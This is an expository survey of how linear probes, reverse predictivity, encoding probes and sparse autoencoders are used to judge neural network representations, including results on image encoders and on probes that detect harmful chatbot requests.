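The theory began as a way to speed up kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. The comparisons become slow when the dataset is large. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), replaced them with random features. They projected each input $x$ onto a random direction $\omega$, added a random offset $b$ and took the cosine:

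$$\psi_\omega(x) = \sqrt 2\,\cos(\omega^\top x + b).$$

They repeated this for many directions, usually a few hundred, and fitted ridge regression to the results. On most of their five datasets, the fitted models were about as accurate as the best kernel machines, although they trained only the final weights. Fitting a linear probe to an untrained network with one hidden layer is the same procedure.

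To see why it works, suppose that a factor $z(x)$ equals a weighted average over all the random features that could be drawn. An untrained network with $d$ units contains a sample of $d$ of them, and a probe can estimate the average from the sample:

$$z(x) = \mathbb E_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big] \;\approx\; \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x).$$

The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, as in an opinion poll. For $k$ factors, Kutluozen and colleagues bound the total at $kK^2R^2/d$, where $K$ limits the size of each random feature and $R$ measures how large the weights $\beta$ must be. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, Rahimi and Recht's paper of the following year, specifies which functions have moderate weights. With cosines, a factor has moderate weights if it doesn't rely heavily on frequencies that the random draw rarely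 produces. Factors that vary slowly with the input usually meet this condition, while rapidly varying ones may need very many units.

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves a limit on the guarantee. Random features cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU unit, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. For some choices of the unit's weights, either the number of random features or the size of the probe's weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Gradient descent can learn such a unit easily.

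Only experiments can show whether networks of ordinary width are wide enough for a given factor to be read out. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that colour was perfectly decodable from untrained copies of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Shape and texture were decodable from the last convolutional layer with more than 60% accuracy in untrained AlexNet but only about 25% in untrained ResNet-50 (chance was 4.3%). Two architectures can therefore differ widely in probe accuracy before training.

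### Two geometries with the same probe score

Kutluozen and colleagues describe two kinds of representation that a linear probe cannot tell apart. Both fit the equation

$$h(x) = A\,z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $z(x)$ contains the factors, $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is everything in the activations that is uncorrelated with the factors. In a linear world model, $\varepsilon$ is small. If there are two factors, the activations lie close to a flat sheet, and moving along the sheet changes the factors in proportion. In the other kind, which they compare to a kernel machine, $\varepsilon$ is large. It contains nonlinear functions of the factors, other properties of the input, or both, and the sheet bends through many further dimensions. A linear probe amounts to viewing the sheet from the one angle at which it looks flat.

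A probe can predict factors perfectly even when they account for little of a representation's variance. Suppose a representation has 768 uncorrelated entries of equal variance, where twelve entries are the factors and the other 756 are unrelated to them. A probe that copies the twelve entries gets an $R^2$ of 1, but the factors account for only 12/768 of the variance, or 1.6%.

### Three diagnostics

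To distinguish the two geometries, Kutluozen and colleagues first run the regression backwards. They predict the activations from the factors and measure the share of variance explained:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h(x) - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting values and $\bar h$ is the mean activation. This is reverse predictivity, or reverse $R^2$, and the ordinary probe's score is then the forward $R^2$.

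The name comes from neuroscience. Researchers had long judged image models by how well their units predict the activity of neurons. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) also used neurons in macaque visual cortex to predict the models' units. Models that explained about half of the neurons' variance often contained units that the neurons could not predict, whereas predictions between monkeys worked equally well in both directions. The units that the neurons did predict were also better at predicting human behaviour, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

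Reverse $R^2$ has a ceiling that depends on the representation. A linear prediction from $r$ independent factors can vary in at most $r$ directions, and no set of $r$ directions contains more variance than the first $r$ principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th component, then

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \;\le\; C_r = \frac{\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_{i\le d}\lambda_i}.$$

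When a model spreads its variance over hundreds of directions, a small set of factors can account for only a small share of it. Dividing by $C_r$ adjusts for this limit when comparing models that spread their variance differently, although in practice the factors could rarely reach the limit.

Spectral concentration, the second diagnostic, measures whether the factors occupy the leading directions, regardless of how much variance those directions have. The researcher keeps the first $r$ principal components, rescales each to the same variance and computes reverse $R^2$. The score is the average share of each leading component's variance that a linear function of the factors explains.

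The third diagnostic is the transfer of a probe from one condition to another, such as a new drawing style.

### Identical probe scores in a simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the diagnostics on networks whose factors they knew exactly. They drew two factors at random from a square and passed them through 256 fixed random cosines, so the networks never received the factors directly. Each network passed the cosines through a hidden ReLU layer to produce a representation, and a linear readout had to recover the factors from it. They trained some networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and others without it. They also fitted probes to untrained networks. For the last column of the table, they trained probes on the central part of the square and tested them on the outer part.

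| Network, width 1,024 | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Forward $R^2$ outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.89 |

The untrained networks' forward $R^2$ was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. Even in the test outside the training range, trained and untrained networks differed only modestly at width 1,024, though they differed clearly at smaller widths. Their reverse $R^2$ differed at every width.

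The difference between the two trained networks matters most for comparing architectures, because both had learned the task perfectly. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute it to the readout. The readout needs large weights to recover a factor from a direction with little variance, and weight decay penalises large weights, so training favours representations in which the factors have large variance. A training setting can therefore change reverse $R^2$ by 0.21 while the architecture and the forward score stay the same. In a related result for linear networks, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports that how well one network's hidden layer linearly predicts another's depends mostly on the type of solution each network has found, and much less on whether the two compute the same function.

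Dividing by the ceiling would have hidden this difference. The network without weight decay had a ceiling of about 0.80, so its factors took up nearly all the variance they could, and its spectral concentration was also close to 1. Its leading directions were the factors, but a fifth of its variance was elsewhere. The raw and normalised figures therefore need to appear together. Spectral concentration also had a weakness in the simulation, where it rose to 0.71 for the untrained networks at width 1,024.

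### Drawn scenes in two styles

To test pretrained encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The same layout can appear in an underwater or a Western style, so that a dolphin in one is a horse in the other. The probes predict twelve numbers, the horizontal position and depth of each figure. The researchers mainly study the base-sized version of DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels, which summarises each image in a vector of 768 activations.

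Probes on this vector reached an average forward $R^2$ of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Much of that gap came from the penalty on the probe. The activations of the untrained encoders had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so a probe needed larger weights to read them. In ridge regression, dividing all activations by a constant $c$ has the same effect as multiplying the penalty $\lambda$ by $c^2$, so a fixed penalty was far stricter on the untrained network. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained score doubled to 0.66 and the pretrained one rose only to 0.91. Using one fixed penalty for A and B could create a similar gap just because B has larger activations.

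Training still raised the scores, especially for the small animals. With the fixed penalty, the untrained encoder reached 0.41 for people and 0.17 for animals, while the pretrained one reached almost 0.9 for both.

Reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for the pretrained encoder and 0.02 for the untrained one, and the choice of penalty barely affected either. More than four fifths of the variance of DINOv3's activations was therefore not linear in the positions. This is partly because there was a ceiling on how much variance the positions could explain. In the underwater scenes, the ceiling was 61%, the share of variance in the first twelve principal components, and the positions explained 21%, or about a third of that maximum. In the pretrained encoder, the variance they explained was concentrated in the leading components, with 90% of it in the first 17, compared with the first 55 to 59 in the untrained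 encoders.

Compared with raw pixels, neither measure shows that the encoder made position easier to read. Probes on the images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, reached a forward $R^2$ of 0.995, higher than on any encoder in the study, probably because each figure moves only within its own lane and so changes the same pixels every time. The pixels' reverse $R^2$ was 0.17, about the same as DINOv3's, and their share of the ceiling was higher than DINOv3's. An untrained copy is a weaker baseline here than the input.

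### The change of drawing style

The style test gives better evidence that DINOv3 learned something about position. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on the average of each image's patch vectors in one style and applied them to the other, after subtracting each style's mean activation. They scored the probes by the correlation between predicted and true positions, which fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained encoder it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the pretrained encoder's lead stayed almost the same, at 0.41 within a style and 0.42 across styles. For the animals, the pretrained probes still reached about 0.76 across styles, while the untrained ones were near zero or below. This is hard to explain if training only made the representation richer, and it implies that the position directions are partly the same in both styles.

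The correlation overstates how well the probes would transfer in practice, because it ignores errors of scale and offset. When probes on the summary vector predicted positions in the other style, their $R^2$ was −58.8. Rescaling the predictions using labelled images from the new style raised it to 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the untrained encoder.

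Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the pretrained patch probes' forward $R^2$ within a style from 0.82 to 0.93 but lowered their correlation across styles from 0.65 to 0.57. The settings that give the best score on familiar data therefore do not necessarily give the best transfer.

Transfer also varied between factors in an earlier set of drawings, each showing a single face. Probes trained on a limited range of face sizes reached an $R^2$ of 0.96 outside that range on pretrained DINOv3 and 0.20 on the untrained copy. For skin hue, $R^2$ outside the training range was below zero on both encoders. With two faces in an image, no factor's $R^2$ exceeded about 0.45, even on the pretrained encoder. The pretrained encoder's success with several figures in SVG-World may therefore depend on the figures' fixed lanes.

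### Larger encoders rank in opposite orders

The same tests on other encoders gave the result most relevant to the question of architecture. DeiT learned from labelled images, CLIP learned from images with captions, and DINOv2 is DINOv3's predecessor. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and the others are transformers. Each cell gives the pretrained score, then the untrained score. All scores use cross-validated penalties and are averaged over the two styles.

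| Encoder | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
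| DeiT base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

From the small to the large DINOv3, forward $R^2$ rises from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse $R^2$ falls from 0.257 to 0.169. Ordinary probes would make the large model's representation look cleaner, although position is more prominent in the small model's. Dividing by the ceiling doesn't change this, and the style test hardly separates the three models.

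Some of the large model's advantage in forward $R^2$ may come from having more functions of the image available, whether or not it learned them. The three versions have 384, 768 and 1,024 activations, and their untrained forward $R^2$ rises from 0.45 to 0.66 to 0.74, as we would expect from random-features theory. Training adds 0.41 to the smallest model's score but only 0.17 to the largest model's. The larger models also have more weights in other places, so width may not be the only cause of the rise in untrained scores.

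Reverse $R^2$ may decline because a larger encoder represents more about textures, outlines and everything else in the scene, so position makes up a smaller share of the representation. This is not necessarily a defect either. It would be odd to call a network less interpretable only because it also represents things that the researchers did not label. The opposite rankings do show that the property meant by "cleaner" has to be specified before anyone can test it. These rankings come from three sizes of one architecture, and the pattern isn't general, since DINOv2 scores well on both measures and CLIP scores poorly on both.

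ResNet-50 has the highest forward and reverse $R^2$ of the pretrained models, but its untrained copy has an even higher forward $R^2$ and transfers better across styles. Without that baseline, the pretrained scores could suggest that convolutional networks represent position more cleanly than transformers. Kutluozen and colleagues left ResNet-50 out of their counts because the untrained copy's normalisation layers had not been adjusted to any data, which makes it hard to compare with the other baselines. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to attribute ResNet-50's high scores to what it learned in training.

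### Mixed results on standard benchmarks

DINOv3 had a higher reverse $R^2$ than its untrained copy on other images, but a lower one on three standard collections of images, each showing a single object whose factors vary. The researchers also left half the combinations of two factors out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on them.

| Benchmark (pretrained / untrained) | Forward $R^2$ | Forward $R^2$, withheld combinations | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling |
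|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.42 / 0.17 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

The untrained encoder has the highest raw reverse $R^2$ in all three cases. When an image shows one object on a plain background, factors such as size, position and colour account for much of the variation between pixels. On 3D Shapes, the pixels alone have a reverse $R^2$ of 0.84. An untrained encoder can therefore score highly if its activations stay close to its input. Testing the probe on withheld combinations doesn't fix this, because those scores are nearly identical to the ordinary ones.

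The results also depend on how researchers code the factors. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the pretrained encoder scored 0.56 lower in reverse $R^2$ than its untrained copy when they coded each cyclic factor as a sine and a cosine, but 0.08 higher when they coded every factor as a position in an ordered list. The difference changed sign in two of the six pairings of a benchmark with DINOv3 or CLIP. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that reverse predictivity should not serve as a general score of encoder quality.

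Results on photographs of faces were closer to those from SVG-World. The factors were 40 yes-or-no attributes from the CelebA collection. DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28–36% of their ceilings, while untrained copies reached 7–11%.

Given these results, Kutluozen and colleagues take a low score on the diagnostics to rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but they don't take a high score to establish one. Reverse $R^2$ and spectral concentration undercount factors that a network represents faithfully along a curve, or in directions that vary little or are rarely active. A linear probe can also fail on factors that the representation encodes linearly in superposition. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose encoders to be linear world models, since such encoders serve many tasks, which can require more than one set of factors.

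### Encoding probes

Reverse $R^2$ gives one number for a whole set of factors. A researcher can measure what each factor contributes by removing it and seeing how much worse the remaining factors predict the activations. Neuroscientists call a model that predicts activity from features an encoder, and one that predicts features from activity a decoder. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) pointed out that nearly all probes of neural networks had been decoders.

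Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, built an encoding probe for wav2vec2, a transformer that processes speech. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound, or phone, with 70.3%, after giving every class equal weight. The two tasks have different numbers of classes and different difficulty, so these figures don't show which property is more prominent. Shen and colleagues then used ridge regression to predict the activations from five sets of features: the speaker, the phones, acoustic measurements such as pitch, grammar, and word embeddings. For each set they computed

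$$\Delta_j = R^2(\text{all features}) - R^2(\text{all features except set } j).$$

In the base model, removing the phones or the acoustic measurements worsened the prediction more than removing the speaker did. So the speaker, though easier to decode, contributed less to the representation.

The difference was more extreme in a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers. In its last four layers, speaker identity accounted for nearly all the variance that the features could explain, and removing the phones made almost no difference. An ordinary probe could still identify phones in those layers well above the baseline. Designers who relied on that probe could correctly report that the layers represent speech sounds, but they would miss that the layers mostly represent speaker identity.

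Like conditional probing, encoding probes can separate features that overlap, such as grammar and word identity. Shen and colleagues found that removing grammar worsened the prediction even when word embeddings remained, in both wav2vec2 and BERT. Word embeddings contributed more than grammar in all three models they compared. However, they warn that a feature set can explain more variance simply because it is richer and has more dimensions, so the ranking of sets is only approximate. Both $\Delta$ values also omit variance that two sets explain equally well, because either set still explains it when the other is removed.

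### Small shares of variance can matter

Encoding probes and reverse $R^2$ both measure a factor's prominence by the variance it explains, but a network may depend heavily on a factor that explains little. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on 32-bit strings to output two features. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether four other bits contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

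Part of the gap came from the order of learning. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Another part arose because a network can compute the hard feature from many different intermediate patterns of the four bits, and the variance of those patterns doesn't count towards the feature itself. When the researchers counted the variance of all these patterns and also trained the hard feature first, the gap vanished.

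A difference in reverse $R^2$ between architectures can therefore have another explanation. If position explains a larger share of the variance in B than in A, B may have learned position earlier in training or may compute it in fewer intermediate steps, and both networks may still rely on it equally for their output.

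## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can score well on an untrained network's representation even though the factors are barely visible in it. A linear probe can also fail to read a concept even if the linear representation hypothesis is true and every concept has its own fixed direction in the representation. This can happen under superposition, when a network stores more concepts than its representation has dimensions, in directions that overlap. Reverse predictivity does not solve this problem because it undercounts concepts that are rarely active.

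### More concepts than dimensions

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, describe such a representation as

$$y = Wz,$$

where $y$ contains the $d$ activations, $z$ contains the strengths of $m$ concepts, and each column of $W$ is the direction of one concept. If $m$ is larger than $d$, there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many versions of $z$ would produce the same $y$. Recovering $z$ requires a further assumption. The usual one is sparsity, meaning that any one input involves at most $k$ of the $m$ concepts, with $k$ much smaller than $m$.

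Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that $y = Wz$. Linear accessibility means that each concept $i$ has a probe vector $b_i$ that recovers its strength from the activations to within some tolerance $\epsilon$. Elhage and colleagues had treated the claims as equivalent, but a representation can be linear without being linearly accessible. The reason is interference. If $w_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W$, the probe for concept $i$ outputs

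$$b_i^\top y = z_i\,(b_i^\top w_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(b_i^\top w_j).$$

The probe's output is exactly $z_i$ if $b_i^\top w_i = 1$ and $b_i$ is perpendicular to every other concept's direction. With two concepts in two dimensions, such a probe exists for each concept even if the directions for "cat" and "happy" partly overlap. With more concepts than dimensions, such probes cannot exist for every concept, so other active concepts affect some probes' outputs.

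The disturbance can be small. If every $b_i^\top w_j$ is below $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active concepts together shift the output by less than $\epsilon$. High-dimensional spaces have room for exponentially many directions that overlap this little, so a representation can hold far more linearly accessible concepts than it has dimensions. But the permitted overlap shrinks as $k$ grows, and directions closer to perpendicular need more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that the required number grows almost with the square of $k$. If any decoding method is allowed, growth in proportion to $k$ is enough, according to older results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. Leaving out constant factors, the two counts are

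$$d_{\text{any method}} \approx k\ln\frac{m}{k}, \qquad d_{\text{linear}} \approx \frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{m}{k}.$$

Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at once, needs about 920 dimensions if the recovery is nonlinear and about 20,000 if it is linear. A transformer with a typical width of 4,096 activations per layer would have more than enough dimensions for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear probes.

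These figures are only rough guides. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the missing constant for nonlinear recovery was about 2, which would raise 920 to 1,840. The linear figure has a bigger problem, because Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound only for tolerances above $\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt m$. That threshold is about 2.2 here, but concept strengths in the theorem run only from −1 to 1, so a probe that always outputs 0 would be accurate enough. The theorem therefore does not apply to this case. With 10 active concepts, the threshold falls to 0.07, the theorem does apply, and the formulas give about 115 and 500 dimensions, both well below 4,096. Whether a real model has too few dimensions for linear probes depends on how many concepts are active at once, which is unknown.

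The theorems also require every concept to be readable in every combination, which is more than most designers need. Probes for a few prominent factors may succeed even in a crowded representation. But crowding is another reason to be careful when A and B differ in width. If B's layers are wider, its concept directions can interfere less, so probes on B could score higher even if A represents the same concepts just as linearly.

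### A probe that fails on a new combination

Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show how a linear probe fails. Let $W$ have the columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-0.7,-0.7)$, so that

$$y_1 = z_1 - 0.7z_3, \qquad y_2 = z_2 - 0.7z_3.$$

All strengths lie between 0 and 1, and at most two concepts are active at a time. The probe must predict whether $z_1$ is above 0.5. Its training data pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3.

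When concepts 1 and 2 are active, $y_1$ equals $z_1$. When concepts 2 and 3 are active, $z_1$ is 0 and $y_1$ is at most 0. The rule "yes if $y_1$ is above 0.5" is therefore correct on every training example and on any held-out example of the same two kinds.

| Strengths $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ | Activations $(y_1, y_2)$ | Correct answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | yes | yes |
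| (0.3, 0.9, 0) | (0.3, 0.9) | no | no |
| (0, 0.6, 0.5) | (−0.35, 0.25) | no | no |
| (0.8, 0, 0.9), new combination | (0.17, −0.63) | yes | no |

In the last row, concept 3 has pulled $y_1$ down from 0.8 to 0.17. If $z_1$ and $z_3$ are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the rule is right about 68% of the time on the new combination, and every error is a missed positive. Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyse a similar layout, where they describe $z_1 > 0.5$ as a safety-relevant threshold, and their probe also misses real dangers on the new combination but never raises a false alarm.

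A decoder that knows $W$ and looks for a sparse explanation can recover the true strengths from $y = (0.17, -0.63)$ by trying each pair of concepts. Concepts 1 and 2 would need $z_2 = -0.63$, and concepts 2 and 3 would need a negative $z_3$, so neither pair is possible. Concepts 1 and 3 give the true values, $z_3 = 0.63/0.7 = 0.9$ and $z_1 = 0.17 + 0.63 = 0.8$. This assumes that strengths cannot be negative, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes in its statement of the linear representation hypothesis. Without that assumption, $z_1 = 0.17$ and $z_2 = -0.63$ would be an equally sparse explanation.

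The nonlinearity needed here is slight. For all three pairs,

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(y_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(-y_2)\big),$$

so a network's later layers could compute the concept's strength in two steps, though not in one. The correct boundary between "yes" and "no" is vertical where $y_2$ is positive and slanted where it is negative. No straight line matches it, so training a linear probe on all three pairs would reduce the errors without removing them. If a linear probe on A fails on a new combination, A may still represent each concept in a perfectly orderly way.

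### How a sparse autoencoder works

The decoder in the example knew $W$, but for a real network nobody does. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn it from the activations, without labels. In the basic form given by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, an encoder turns the activations $y$ into a code $c$, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the code:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,y + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D\,c + b_D.$$

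Training minimises

$$\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c\rVert_1 .$$

The code has far more entries than $y$, often tens of thousands, and researchers call these entries latents. The first term of the loss measures reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the latents' values, which drives most of them to zero. If training succeeds, each column of $W_D$ points in the direction of one concept, and the matching latent gives that concept's strength. The columns form the dictionary. Later designs mostly change how the encoder enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

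*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a condition under which there is one right dictionary. If the data contain every combination of concepts, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input perfectly must use twice as many entries at once for some inputs. The training data in the three-concept example did not contain every combination, and real data probably don't either.

The pressure towards sparsity can also distort the latents. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, which occurs when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE that learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" can represent a pig with one active latent instead of two. Similarly, a latent for words starting with S might respond to 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%.

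Many researchers nevertheless expected probes on SAE latents to generalise better than probes on raw activations. A probe trained on thousands of activations can pick up many slight correlations in its training data. If a few latents represent the relevant concepts, a probe restricted to those latents should pick up fewer of these correlations. In the three-concept example, a probe on a latent equal to $z_1$ would be correct whichever other concept was active.

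However, the basic encoder cannot produce such a latent. Each latent is a ReLU applied to a weighted sum of activations, so thresholding one latent divides the activations with a straight boundary, as a linear probe does. No single latent could therefore be right on all three pairs. A probe on several latents, or a TopK encoder, could produce a bent boundary.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of that expectation in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, ranging from the sport an athlete plays to whether one sentence implies another, and ran them mainly through the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they took the activations at the last token, selected the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those latents.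 They compared this probe with five kinds of probe on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of other probing methods improved test scores, using what they call a "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded only its test score, both with and without SAE probes among the options. Picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have favoured SAEs through luck alone. With enough balanced data, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them slightly lowered the average test score.

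They had expected more from SAEs in difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half the labels at random. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. (For flipped labels they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation labels were corrupted too.)

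The researchers also made the test data differ from the training data on eight datasets. Three of the test sets were translations, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of standard language tests. Logistic regression on raw activations generalised better overall than probes on sparse autoencoder latents. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase. The latent's meaning was clear to a human reader but narrower than the concept the researchers wanted.

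To check whether irrelevant latents were causing the failures, they had a language model rank eight latents for each of three tasks by relevance, based on the latents' written descriptions, and then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC on two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, which was much less than the change of data had lowered it. The main problem was therefore that relevant latents did not generalise to the new data.

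Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found that SAE probes did slightly better on one task, detecting misuse related to biology. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the baseline may have been too weak. Bricken and colleagues took the maximum of each SAE latent over all tokens in a prompt and did the same with each raw activation, even though individual raw activations need not correspond to anything meaningful. On a sample of 60 datasets, SAE probes that pooled tokens this way beat last-token probes on raw activations 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also let the raw-activation probes combine tokens, using a learned weighting, the SAE probes won only 8.7% of the time.

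The most favourable result for SAEs came from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about 25% of which were mislabelled according to a vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE latent that responds to ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels. However, ordinary logistic regression could also have revealed the problem, because most of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were mislabelled.

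### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the same expectation in depth on one task in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks*. They trained probes to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. A harmful request still counted as harmful if it contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's refusals. The 4,046 training prompts came from one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions. Some harmful prompts had jailbreaks added, and some prompts had instructions that made them innocuous, such as a request to count the words.

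The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from different collections than the training prompts and used different jailbreaks and innocuous instructions. Some were harmless requests that sound harmful. A probe that had learned the style of the training prompts, or the wording of particular jailbreaks, should therefore have done badly.

Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect even on these prompts. Probes on single SAE latents did worse, although training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap. With five or more latents, SAE probes were almost perfect on data like the training set but transferred less well than the raw-activation probes, the reverse of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did slightly worse than one trained on the raw activations, so the reconstruction lost some useful information.

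The comparison may have been slightly unfair to SAEs, because inspecting their latents helped the team clean the training data for both kinds of probe. One latent responded to question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before fitting the final probes. Without this cleaning, the raw-activation probes might have learned to rely on the presence of questions.

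The team decided to put less effort into SAE research, partly because of these results and partly because SAEs had done poorly in other work, including attempts to remove knowledge from models.

### Objections to the tests

Marks, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote *SAEBench*, argued that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, rather than how well an SAE decomposes a representation. Even if an SAE found every concept perfectly, he argued, a probe limited to a few latents might not generalise much better than a probe on all the activations. He considered a negative answer useful, but more as evidence about this use of interpretability in general than as evidence of a flaw in SAEs.

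Marks said a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents. His example was a classifier that predicts professions from biographies but has learned to rely on gender. People can read the descriptions of the latents and remove the latents about gender, even without data in which gender and profession vary separately. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on that task.

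Another commenter on the DeepMind results pointed out that the tests start from a human concept. The model may have its own concept that is very close to harmful intent but not identical to it. An SAE that found the model's concept exactly would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though the SAE would describe the model more accurately. The commenter suggested testing instead how well latents predict the model's future behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

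In reply to Marks, a member of the DeepMind team said that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggested the SAEs had missed the relevant concepts. Smith and colleagues had become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that a probe on the model's "true" features might have only a mild advantage.

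I find Marks's objection persuasive as far as it goes.

It weakens the inference from a poor probe score to a poor decomposition, but it doesn't explain away the living-room latent's failure. Anyone reading that latent's description would have expected it to detect the concept, not just the English phrase.

### What a few latents can predict

SAE researchers also use probes to compare one SAE design with another, which is close to the comparison between architectures A and B. The sparse-probing test in *SAEBench* has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues average every latent over the tokens of a text, select the one, two or five latents whose averages differ most between the classes, and fit a logistic regression to them. The score measures whether a few units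 encode a factor. Researchers use similar tests on architectures that are sparse from the start.

All the SAEs clearly beat the same procedure applied to individual activations of the residual stream, which scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. This baseline is easy to beat because the residual stream's units need not correspond to concepts. The seven SAE designs scored within a narrow range.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with a harder baseline, SAEs whose encoder or dictionary stayed at or close to its random starting values. The baseline SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones. Much of the SAEs' advantage over raw activations may therefore come from having tens of thousands of latents to choose from, as with wide untrained networks.

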